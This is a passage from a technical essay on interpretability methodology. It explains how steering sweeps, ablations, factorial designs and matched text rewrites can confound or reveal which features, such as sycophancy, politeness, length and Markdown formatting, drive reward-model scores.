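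Before steering, the model agreed with 93% of statements on the topics where it went along with both sides, and with 96% of a comparable set of true factual statements. Steering cut the first rate by 89% and the second by 14%. An ordinary sycophancy test would not have detected the loss of agreement with true statements because it would have included only the false versions, such as a flat Earth, which the model accepted less than 6% of the time even without steering.

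Percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference. In log-odds, sycophantic agreement fell by about 4.8 and agreement with true statements by about 1.6, a ratio of roughly three, compared with six in percentage points. The push towards disagreement was still far from equal across the two kinds of statement. A random direction produced a gap of only 7 percentage points between the two reductions, compared with 75 for the feature's direction.

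The direction therefore had a strong and structured influence on agreement without being specific to sycophancy. Buchan's dose sweep shows the same thing:

| Coefficient | Sycophantic agreement | Agreement with true statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 9% | 72% |

At a coefficient of 4, more than 32% of responses were invalid. A researcher who plotted only sycophantic agreement, for coefficients up to 2, would see a steep, steady fall and might conclude that the direction represents sycophancy.

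Comparing activations would not have revealed the problem either. The model's activations before sycophantic agreement and before factual agreement occupied largely different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the steering direction overlapped about equally with both, so it did not distinguish between them.

The side effect also depended on the prompt. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to talk like a friend in a casual conversation. Steering at a coefficient of 1 reduced agreement with a set of true statements by only 3% with that prompt, but from 100% to 70% with a neutral one. The study covers one model and a few dozen topics, and the same method hardly worked on Mistral-7B, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

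Researchers can run the same test on a reward model with four texts per topic, pairing a true and a false user statement each with an agreeing and a disagreeing response. Capping the agreement feature at a low value is better than adding a vector, which might raise all four rewards equally. If the feature represents sycophancy, the cap should reduce the agreeing response's reward advantage when the user is wrong but not change it when the user is right. If the advantage shrinks in both cases, the feature represents something broader.

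### Comparing target and off-target effects

Before the sweep, the researcher should list the rival explanations and, for each one, choose an outcome that it would change but the claimed effect would not. *Negative controls and how to use them* recommends also specifying the source and expected direction of the bias in advance. If the claim is that politeness drives reward, one rival explanation is that steering damages the model generally, which should shrink the lead of correct answers over incorrect ones. Steering usually changes every score a little, so the researcher also needs to set a tolerance, which might be a loss of up to 0.2 points in that lead.

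Each control outcome needs its own dose-response curve. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that side effects in language models generally grow with the intended effect, but that weak steering sometimes improves unrelated scores. A control outcome might therefore rise at low doses and fall at higher ones, so a researcher who tested only the dose where it returned to its starting value would miss the side effects.

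This invented example uses two features, politeness and gratitude. The accuracy loss is how many points the lead of correct answers over incorrect ones shrinks by.

| Dose, in standard deviations | Reward gain, politeness | Accuracy loss, politeness | Reward gain, gratitude | Accuracy loss, gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
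| 3 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With a tolerance of 0.2 for accuracy loss, politeness looks specific at a dose of 1 but not at a dose of 2. The reward gain is 0.6d and the accuracy loss is 0.1d², so the gain grows linearly with dose and the loss grows quadratically. The loss reaches the tolerance at a dose of about 1.4, where the reward has risen by 0.85 points. The steering evidence for politeness is good up to that dose, but beyond it some of the gain might come from damage. Duan found a similar change in GPT-2, where the features predicted to be clean caused less collateral damage at coefficients of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage weakened at 2. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work in which low steering strengths preserved a language model's abilities and higher ones increasingly degraded them.

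Politeness is more specific than gratitude at any given gain in reward, although gratitude reduces accuracy about half as much at every dose. Gratitude also has half the effect on reward, so it needs a dose of 2 to raise reward by 0.6 points, which lowers accuracy by 0.20 points. Politeness needs a dose of 1, which lowers accuracy by 0.10 points. Researchers should therefore compare features, and control directions, at doses that produce the same target effect. If a control direction never reaches that effect within the permitted range, they should report that this comparison could not be made.

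A feature passes only if the whole 95% interval for the accuracy loss lies within the tolerance. A loss that is not statistically significant can still fail this test. If the estimated loss is 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.15, the interval runs from −0.24 to 0.34, and the true loss could easily exceed the tolerance.

*Negative controls* warns that a control can pass because two opposing biases cancel out, or fail for reasons that do not affect the main result. In a steering experiment, rises on some pairs can likewise cancel falls on others, so the report should also give the average absolute change. If the lead falls, politeness may be making the model more lenient about errors. An experimenter can check this by testing whether irrelevant contrast directions, such as gardening versus cooking, reduce accuracy by the same amount for the same gain in reward. If they do, the drop is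 probably a general effect of steering.

### Separating a shared effect from a specific one

Ong and colleagues' results suggest that many side effects have a common source. They steered each behaviour at five doses and fitted a straight line to the ratings of each of the 67 behaviours. One pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the slopes. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed ratings by about 0.007 points, so they are a poor guide to the side effects of steering along a meaningful direction.

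The similarity between two directions is not a much better predictor of side effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of their variation, and the best alternative explained 23%. One reason is that side effects need not be mutual. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

With slopes for several directions and several outcomes, a researcher can estimate how much of a reward slope comes from a shared effect. The linear model of confounding from Miao also fits steering, with the shared effect in place of the confounder:

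slope of outcome p for direction k = specific effect + δₖαₚ

Here δₖ is the amount of the shared effect that direction k produces, and αₚ is how strongly outcome p responds to it. Suppose a verbosity direction has a slope of 0.9 on reward and 0.3 on accuracy, and a gardening direction has slopes of 0.4 and 0.2. If the verbosity direction has no specific effect on accuracy, and the gardening direction has no specific effect on either outcome, then

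shared part of the verbosity slope on reward = 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.6

This leaves 0.3 points for verbosity itself.

The researcher may not know which directions and outcomes meet these conditions. Miao's solution is to repeat the calculation for every combination of another direction and another outcome, assuming only that specific effects are not too widespread. Let K be the number of directions and P the number of outcomes. Suppose at most K* directions have a specific effect on reward, and the tested direction and any one other together have specific effects on at most P* outcomes. If the tested direction has no specific effect on reward, the share of estimates that are smaller than its slope can be no more than

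τ = 1 − (K − 1 − K*)(P − 1 − P*) / ((K − 1)(P − 1))

The same limit applies to the share of estimates that are larger. With 20 directions, 10 outcomes, K* = 5 and P* = 4, τ is 0.59. If 75% of the estimates are below 0.9, then, apart from sampling error, the shared effect alone cannot explain the verbosity slope.

The assumption would fail if small specific effects were present everywhere, so Miao also gives a stricter count that allows for them. If such effects can make up 10% of any slope, an estimate counts as smaller only if it is below 0.66, which is 74% of the verbosity slope. The estimate of 0.6 still counts as smaller under this rule, but not with an allowance of 20%, which lowers the cut-off to 0.48.

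The assumption that specific effects are rare looks doubtful for language models. Ong and colleagues found that about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after they removed the dominant pattern, and that the side effects' slopes had nearly five effective dimensions rather than one. Miao's version allows for several confounders, but it cannot help if most directions specifically affect most outcomes. Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by choosing largely unrelated outcomes, such as arithmetic, politeness and grammar, instead of several measures of how elaborate an answer is.

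## Confounding through correlated features

Some confounding comes from a feature that usually accompanies the tested one, as warmth accompanies politeness. During the search for features, politeness may look important because it varies with the reward, even though warmth is what affects the reward. A steering experiment can expose this mistake, because adding politeness alone should hardly change the reward. But the steered direction for politeness may contain part of the warmth feature, in which case steering adds both.

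### Features chosen because they vary with reward

Researchers usually begin a search for reward features by running the model on many ordinary responses and ranking the features by how closely their activations follow the reward. *ICON decomposition* (2026) explains that when concepts are scored one at a time, two concepts that tend to occur together each get credit for the variation they share, so a concept that the model never used can look important.

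In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that no ranking of this kind can, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary texts reveal the model's output only at the activations those texts produce. Let f(h) be the output at activation h, let h₁ be one observed activation, and let u be a direction at right angles to every difference between observed activations. Now define a second possible model:

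f*(h) = f(h) + c(u · (h − h₁))

The added term is zero on every observed text, so both models produce the same data. But steering by one unit along u changes f* by c more than it changes f, and c can be any number, so the data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

The argument applies whenever the steering vector lies even partly outside the span of the observed activations. In the study, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so it spanned at most ten dimensions, and typically more than 99.9% of the vector's length lay outside them. A larger dataset helps only gradually, since 1,000 texts span at most 999 of Skywork's 4,096 dimensions. Directions computed as a difference between average activations are an exception, because they lie within the span of the texts that produced them. At a reward head, where the output is nearly linear, ordinary text therefore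 determines their slopes, as it seems to have in Nadaf's experiment.

Guo and colleagues also explained why the slope they fitted to ordinary prompts was usually so much larger than the effect of steering. The gap between this linear probe's prediction and the gradient effect, which is the effect of a small intervention, has exactly three parts:

probe prediction − gradient effect = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

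The table gives a small example of each.

| Term | Source of the error | Example | Probe prediction | Gradient effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output is curved, so the slope between texts differs from the slope at each text | The activation x is −1 or 1, the output is x³, and the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted variable | Something else moves with the feature on ordinary text but not under the intervention | The activation is (x, x), the output is the second entry, and the edit adds 1 to the first | 1 | 0 |
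| Edit-gradient covariance | The size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across texts | The activation x is 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and the edit sets x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The middle row, where two quantities always match on ordinary text, is an example of confounding by a correlated feature. The last row matters for ablation but not for steering, because steering adds the same vector to every text. In that row, setting x to 0 changes the output by −1 on one text and by 0 on the other, an average of −0.5. The probe gives the right answer, but the gradient overestimates the change.

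In real language models, the gradient did far better. Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four models. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than chance because it used each feature only at the final token, and the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong. In three of the models, the probe predicted almost no effect for about a third of the features that the initial search had selected, even though the gradient effect was not negligible. Nearly all of these features were inactive at the final token. A reward-model search that uses only the final activation would also miss such features.

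A feature's rank can be a misleading guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation altered the activations four times as much. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but the pattern also appears in their steering results. At a dose equal to each feature's largest natural activation, ranking by gradient put the feature with the strongest measured effect first in 16 of 28 comparisons. The original ranking did so in three and the probe in one.

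Computing a gradient takes one backward pass per text, so a researcher can use gradients to screen thousands of features before a sweep. Gradients cannot replace the sweep, because for most features their predictions fail at five times the largest natural activation.

### Reasoning features that tracked completeness

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026) shows how a search can produce convincing features for the wrong property. The researchers trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on high-reward and low-reward solutions. They used a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they separate perfectly, to measure how well the two groups separated. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 features and 0.79 with only the features that individually distinguished the groups, which made those features seem to represent good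 reasoning.

Part of this success was circular, because the researchers had selected features that separated these texts and then measured the separation on the same texts. When they repeated the procedure with an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text, no feature passed the selection test.

The groups also differed in simpler ways. Among the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed final answer and 100% properly closed their reasoning section, compared with 69% and 83% of the low-reward ones. A classifier that used only these two cues and length reached an AUC of 0.70. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers concluded that the apparent reasoning features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete.

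This is good evidence against calling them reasoning features, but weaker evidence that completeness explains them. The 0.70 has a margin of ±0.20, and a classifier that used the whole text still reached 0.83 after the researchers removed the words that mark an answer, so the groups must also differ in other vocabulary, perhaps because they contain different kinds of problem. The study included no interventions. A fairer search would compare complete solutions of similar length to the same problem.

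### A small impurity with a large effect

Steering can show that a feature has no effect on reward only if the feature's direction does not also encode other features. *ICON decomposition* describes an experiment on photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions for beards and neckties nearly coincided, and steering an image generator towards neckties also added facial hair. Language models have similar problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

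Better data will not always separate two features. Toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so some overlap between those features may be unavoidable. Superposition can also force features to overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions.

The earlier formula for a mixed vector shows how much an impurity matters. Let a be the intended feature's direction and b the other feature's, both of length one and at right angles. A steering vector of length one with weight k on b is

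v = √(1 − k²) a + k b

If A and B are the changes in reward per unit of a and b, and the reward responds roughly linearly, then

slope of v = √(1 − k²) A + k B

Suppose k is 0.2, B is 5 points and the sweep gives a slope of 1.3. Then

A = (1.3 − 0.2 × 5) / √(1 − 0.2²) = 0.3 / 0.98 = 0.31

The intended feature accounts for less than a quarter of the measured slope. The impurity makes up only 4% of the vector's squared length, but it accounts for the other 77% of the slope because the model responds to it so strongly. The cosine between v and a would be 0.98, so a researcher comparing them would probably call them the same direction.

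The next table shows what the same slope of 1.3 would imply about A for other impurities.

| Weight k | A if B = 2 | A if B = 5 | A if B = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | −0.21 | −1.15 |

In three of the nine cases the intended feature actually lowers the reward.

### A sensitivity bound for steering

Often the researcher doesn't know what the impurity is. They can still work out how strong it would have to be. If the weight on b is at most K and the slope of b is at most M, then

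A ≥ (slope − K × M) / √(1 − K²)

If K × M is smaller than the measured slope, the intended feature must have a positive effect. With a slope of 1.3 and an M of 5, an impurity can account for the whole slope only if its weight is at least 1.3/5, or 0.26. To allow for sampling error, the researcher should use the lower end of the slope's confidence interval. If that is 1.1, the critical weight falls to 0.22. The same test covers several impurities, because their weighted sum is also a direction and can replace b.

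At small doses, no direction of length one can have a slope greater than the length of the average gradient, so that length can serve as M. In Nadaf's Skywork experiment it is about 2.9 points per unit, calculated by dividing slope by cosine. The agreement direction had a slope of 1.00. An impurity would need a weight of at least 0.35 to explain all of that slope, and 0.35 would be enough only if the impurity pointed exactly along the reward direction. An impurity with half the maximum slope would need a weight of 0.69. Such weights are plausible in that model, where directions for different kinds of quality had cosines of 0.53 or more with one another.

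Epidemiologists have a similar tool for observational studies, the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away an observed risk ratio (RR):

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) applies the E-value to a 1958 American study in which 397 of 78,954 smokers and 51 of 108,829 non-smokers had lung cancer. The risk ratio is 10.73 and the E-value is 20.95. If smoking were harmless and the difference came from a hidden trait 20.95 times as common among smokers, that trait would also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least 20.95. If either ratio were smaller, the other would have to be larger, and neither could be below 10.73. The textbook presents this as a mathematical version of Hill's first consideration, strength.

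The steering bound has the same logic, but a steep slope protects a claim less than a high risk ratio does. A confounder can produce a risk ratio of 10.73 only if both of its links are strong. In steering, only the product of the two links matters, so a weight of 0.05 is enough if the model is sensitive enough to the impurity. The main advantage of steering is that researchers can test a suspected feature b directly, by calculating k as the cosine between v and b and measuring B with another sweep. The bound is for impurities that nobody has thought of. The critical weight is only the slope divided by a constant, so reporting it adds little unless the cosines between v and other known features are reported too.

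### Subtracting the other feature

The obvious remedy is to remove b from the steering vector and restore the vector's length:

v′ = v − (v · b)b, divided by its own length

With the numbers above, v′ is exactly a, and the slope falls from 1.3 to 0.31. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) extends this to several related vectors, such as those for coordination and power, so that steering one leaves the measured values of the others unchanged. *ConceptBasis* (2026) tries to prevent the problem earlier by estimating all the concept directions in one regression, so that each direction describes what its concept adds when the others are held constant.

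Subtraction is only as accurate as the researcher's estimate of b. Suppose the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the real b, and its remaining component has no effect on the reward. Subtracting it leaves a weight of about 0.07 on b, and the slope is 0.67, more than twice the correct value of 0.31. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that a single subtraction often fails to remove a concept completely, while repeated subtraction can damage other features that correlate with it.

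The researcher also has to decide which feature to assign the overlap to. If politeness and warmth really share something, subtracting warmth from politeness assigns all of it to warmth, while subtracting politeness from warmth assigns it to politeness. The slope measured after subtracting warmth is correct for what remains of politeness, but that remainder may no longer match what people mean by the word. Reporting the slopes from before and after subtraction is more honest than reporting only one, because the difference between them shows how much the result depends on this decision.

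When the other feature is unknown, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) offers a way to look for it. The method pairs activations from positive and negative examples to make many steering vectors, trains an SAE on those vectors, and steers with each direction the SAE finds to learn what it does. In a reward model, one could measure the slope for each direction separately to see which one produces the rise in reward.

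### Steering both features

A factorial design varies two features together, so that every dose of one occurs with every dose of the other. With x and y as the doses of a and b, the researcher fits

change in reward = Ax + By + Cxy

where C is the interaction, the amount by which one feature alters the effect of the other. Three doses of each feature make nine runs per text. The advantage over ordinary text is that x and y are uncorrelated by design. If politeness and warmth have a correlation of 0.95 in ordinary responses, a regression on those responses gives each slope a standard error about 3.2 times as large as it would be without the correlation.

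The design has to cross b with v′, the vector after subtraction, but researchers can easily use the impure vector v by mistake. If they do, and the effects add up, v raises the reward by 1.3 at every dose of b. Most of that 1.3 comes from warmth inside v, but a researcher could mistake the constant increase for proof that v works independently of warmth.

Crossing v with b is still a useful check on whether their effects add, as the mixing formula assumes. Suppose v alone raises the reward by 1.3 points and b alone raises it by 5.0. If both together raise it by 6.3, the formula holds. If they raise it by only 5.4, v adds 0.4 once warmth is high, which suggests that the two vectors depend on the same limited signal. Normalisation could also shrink v's effect when b is present, so the researcher should repeat the test with an unrelated direction in place of b. If v loses about as much of its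 effect as before, v and b probably don't share a signal.

Testing every pair soon takes a lot of compute, since 20 features make 190 pairs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses a screen that takes less compute, steering the main feature for each concept and measuring the change in every concept. The resulting grid shows whether a feature affects only its own concept, and whether any other feature affects that concept as much. A researcher could reserve the factorial design for pairs that fail this screen. Large doses of both features, or high politeness with low warmth, may also create combinations that never occur in ordinary text, so small doses in both directions are better than a few large ones.

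### Matched text pairs

Researchers can also change a property by rewriting the response instead of using a steering vector. This method was already established for studying text classifiers when Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) adapted it to reward models in *RATE*. They asked GPT-4o to change one property of a response, such as its sentiment, and leave everything else alone, but GPT-4o also changed other things.

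The researchers demonstrated the problem with a feature that should not affect the reward, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite reviews to remove or add an initial vowel. One review with typos scored −7.6 and its rewritten version scored −5.6, so the initial vowel seems to lower the reward by two points, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos.

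Their solution was to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and it also scored −5.6. For a response that has the property, the estimate is

effect = reward after two rewrites − reward after one rewrite

GPT-4o has now rewritten both texts, so its usual corrections cancel out, and the estimated effect for this review is zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites fell further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

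Reber and colleagues proved that double rewriting gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the property. Typo correction satisfies both assumptions, but length probably violates the first, because a model has to invent material to lengthen an answer and choose what to delete to shorten it. This weakens their finding that the apparent preference for long answers in several reward models was largely an artefact of comparing naturally long and short responses. The double rewrites measure the effect of the extra text that GPT-4o writes, which may be less valuable than what a person would add.

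*BiasReducer* (2026) pools the changes from forward and reverse rewrites to estimate how rewriting itself changes the activations, separately from any named property. The same idea could improve steering vectors. A politeness direction built from original and rewritten answers will include whatever the rewriting model habitually changes. Building it from first and second rewrites should cancel much of that, although traits that GPT-4o adds or removes along with politeness, such as warmth, will remain.

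### Adjusting for length

Researchers try to remove the effect of length more often than that of any other correlated feature, because length is easy to measure and varies with many other features. They usually regress reward on length and other properties, then subtract the part of the reward that length predicts.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) shows why a regression can mislead even when it includes quality. A hidden variable makes responses both better and longer, and people's preferences depend only on quality. The reward model takes length and a noisy measure of quality as inputs. Length gets a weight of about 0.53 although its real effect is zero, because it carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses. Fokoué reports that statistically removing length from the other variables brings its weight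 to about zero. In a linear model, however, that procedure leaves the weight on quality unchanged. The zero therefore seems to come from leaving length out of the final score, which assumes that length has no effect and so can't test whether it does.

Some reward models build in this assumption. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe CausalRM, which splits the final activation into "causal" and "non-causal" parts. The reward head can use only the causal part. A second head is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the network is trained to make that impossible. The researchers treat length and flattering phrases as non-causal from the start.

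On mathematics problems, CausalRM's average reward hardly changed with answer length (the standard deviation across groups of short and long answers was 0.03). The other models' rewards varied more and tended to be lower for long answers, although reward models are usually criticised for favouring them. CausalRM also ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for a standard reward model, so being less sensitive to length did not make it less accurate.

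However, Yang and colleagues produced the flat curve by grouping existing answers by length, not by varying length experimentally, and they included only answers that had been preferred in their pairs. Longer answers may belong to harder problems, so opposite effects of length and difficulty could cancel out. The word "causal" in the model's name is also not evidence that any particular feature in its causal part affects reward. That part may contain many correlated features with no effect of their own, so a researcher would still need to test its features by steering them.

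Removing a length bias can also shift the problem to another feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a version of Skywork, with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a bias was removed or replaced by another in this way. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell the difference.

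In a steering experiment, a slope adjusted for length can still be confounded. The remaining effect may come from confidence, formatting or anything else that varied with length, so the researcher should also check the adjusted direction's cosine similarity with those features.

### Consequences that should stay in the estimate

All these remedies can remove part of the effect being measured. Suppose that making answers more thorough raises the reward by 1.0 point, and that 0.6 of this comes from the examples that thorough answers contain. Comparing only answers with the same number of examples gives an effect of 0.4. This correctly measures the effect of thoroughness apart from examples, but it understates the total effect by more than half. Controlling for length can cause the same problem, because explaining something properly often takes more words.

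The standard rule in causal inference is to adjust for common causes but not for consequences of the treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns against including variables that the treatment affects, and Fokoué's version for causal diagrams is that adjustment variables must not be descendants of the treatment. In a population, it is often unclear which of two correlated things came first. The order is easier to determine in a network, because activations at one layer cannot depend on later layers.

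A researcher who steers at layer 16 can therefore subtract warmth from the vector there, since any warmth at that layer is part of the injection. If a warmth feature rises at layer 24, however, later layers may have computed it from politeness, and holding it at its unsteered value would then remove a real effect. To find out, the researcher can steer again with warmth subtracted from the layer 16 vector. If the later feature no longer rises, the warmth in the original vector was responsible. If it still rises, and the subtraction was reasonably complete, later layers probably compute warmth from politeness, and the resulting reward is an effect of politeness.

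## Removing the feature and repeating the test

A steering sweep adds more of a feature than the text supplied, so it tests only the injection claim. Testing the contribution claim requires ablation, which is closer to Hill's "experiment" because it removes the suspected cause and checks whether the effect declines. In the terms of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), steering suggests that a direction is sufficient for an effect in one context, while ablation suggests that a feature is necessary for it on the texts tested.

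### Large effects of adding, small effects of removing

Adding a large vector along a feature's direction and setting the feature to a natural value can have very different effects. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied an SAE feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B that is more active on names the model does not know. Adding a vector about twice as long as the usual activation along this feature's direction raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high but natural value at the last token of the name changed the share by only 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2).

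They also swapped natural values between matched questions, one about a familiar name and one about an unfamiliar name. "Installing" gives the familiar question the unfamiliar question's value, and "removing" does the reverse. The table gives each effect as a share of the natural difference in behaviour. Behaviour here means how often the model declines or, in the last row, how strongly it prefers a singular verb.

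| Representation | Installed | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name SAE feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 147 grammar features together, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In Llama, the direction's natural value is nearly enough to make the model decline, but removing the direction has little effect. Gemma's direction shows the opposite pattern. A researcher who only added features would rank Llama's direction far above Gemma's, and one who only removed them would reverse that ranking.

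Removing a feature can seem to have little effect because the removal covers too little of the text. Che and Li lowered refusals by 6 points when they removed a separate refusal direction at one layer and token, and by 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token. *Many Are My Names* (2026) mentions a similar preliminary check, in which ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour tied to it because the model recomputed the same information at other tokens. An ablation should therefore cover at least the token positions steered in the sweep.

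### When other pathways compensate

A feature can also contribute to the reward even when removing it has little effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-studied example from GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model choose "Mary". Ablating all three reduces Mary's lead over John from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The three Qwen features of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen fit the same pattern, since suppressing them did harm only when all three were suppressed together.

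To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure each component's ablation effect twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank components by the increase. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. A researcher could do the same with reward features by ablating the strongest one and repeating the screen.

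Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on. They varied how much of a signal they removed while four language models judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded reliably, roughly in proportion to the amount removed, as long as the signal stayed within its natural range. Of those, 52 were already opposing the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal also removed the opposition. A researcher can look for either pattern by removing a quarter, half and three quarters of a feature and plotting the downstream response. A straight line suggests that a component was already opposing the feature, whereas a bend suggests a backup that starts working at some point.

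The choice of baseline determines how much of a feature's activation an ablation removes. If a feature has an activation of 6 on some text and an average activation of 4, setting it to zero removes 6 units and setting it to the average removes 2. If the response is linear, the first ablation has three times the effect of the second. An ablation result should therefore include the amount removed, just as a steering result should include the dose.

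When the model compensates for a removed feature, a small ablation effect can still accurately measure the feature's contribution, meaning how much the reward would change without the feature's activation. But it would be a mistake to conclude from the small effect that the model ignores the feature.

### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf found the mismatch between direct contributions to the reward and patching effects across 64 components of each reward model (the attention module and MLP in each of 32 layers). Nadaf patched each component's output from the rejected response into the preferred one. The table gives the average rank correlations by category.

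| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first in its category. Three of the six have p-values below 0.05, but these treat the 64 components as the sample, so each applies only to its own pair. For generalizing to other preference pairs, the sample size is three per model. Treating the three as random draws gives a 95% interval from −0.73 to 0.21 for Skywork's average and from −0.58 to 0.52 for ArmoRM's. The typical correlation could therefore be clearly negative, zero or, in ArmoRM, fairly strongly positive. The sample does support the claim that, on some pairs, the largest contributors are not the components with the largest patching effects.

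The patching procedure may also have produced part of the gap. The patch copies activations only up to the length of the shorter response, so if the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activation. The last MLP can affect the score only through that token, so its patching effect is then exactly zero, however much it contributes. Nadaf attributes the near-zero patching effects of late MLPs to parallel pathways that compensate, but this cannot explain the last MLP's effect because no later layer is left to compensate. Patching the first MLP combines one response's word-level information with another response's words. The resulting change of 30.31 points is nearly five times Skywork's average helpfulness margin, so it may partly reflect this mismatch.

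### Switching off formatting features

The best ablation evidence from reward models comes from SteerRM, published by Sun and colleagues in March 2026, which aimed to reduce reward models' preference for Markdown formatting. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown, then removed the markup without changing the words. The researchers ran both versions through a reward model and used SAEs trained on the underlying Llama model to find features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. They ranked these features by the average difference in activation divided by its variability, then set the top ten across the first ten layers to zero.

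They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, where each model should prefer a correct response to an incorrect one. On the Hard split, the incorrect response has better formatting. On the Easy split, the correct one usually does, and on the Normal split, both have the same formatting. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the ablation.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
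|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| Llama Base-RM | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama Instruct-RM | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

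Ablating the feature raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1, so the models depended less on formatting. Overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 69.5% to 69.9%.

The gain in Hard accuracy would be weak evidence by itself, because general damage pushes every accuracy towards 50% and would raise a score of 34% or 47%. But damage should also have substantially lowered Normal accuracy, which fell by only about a point. Damage also could not have taken four of the models to between 54% and 61% on the Hard split. Together, these results are good evidence that the ten features as a group contribute to the preference for formatted answers. The features account for only part of it, since the average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5. In Skywork, switching off more features, up to 50, brought the splits closer together, which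 is a rough dose-response curve for removal.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average activation difference between Markdown and plain text at each layer they edited. Overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. They conclude that removing the bias requires separating features with an SAE, but they did not match doses in the comparison. The residual stream carries each subtraction forward, so subtracting the full difference again at the next layer probably removed too much. Skywork scored 20.8% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard, a strong preference for plain text that looks like the result of an overdose.

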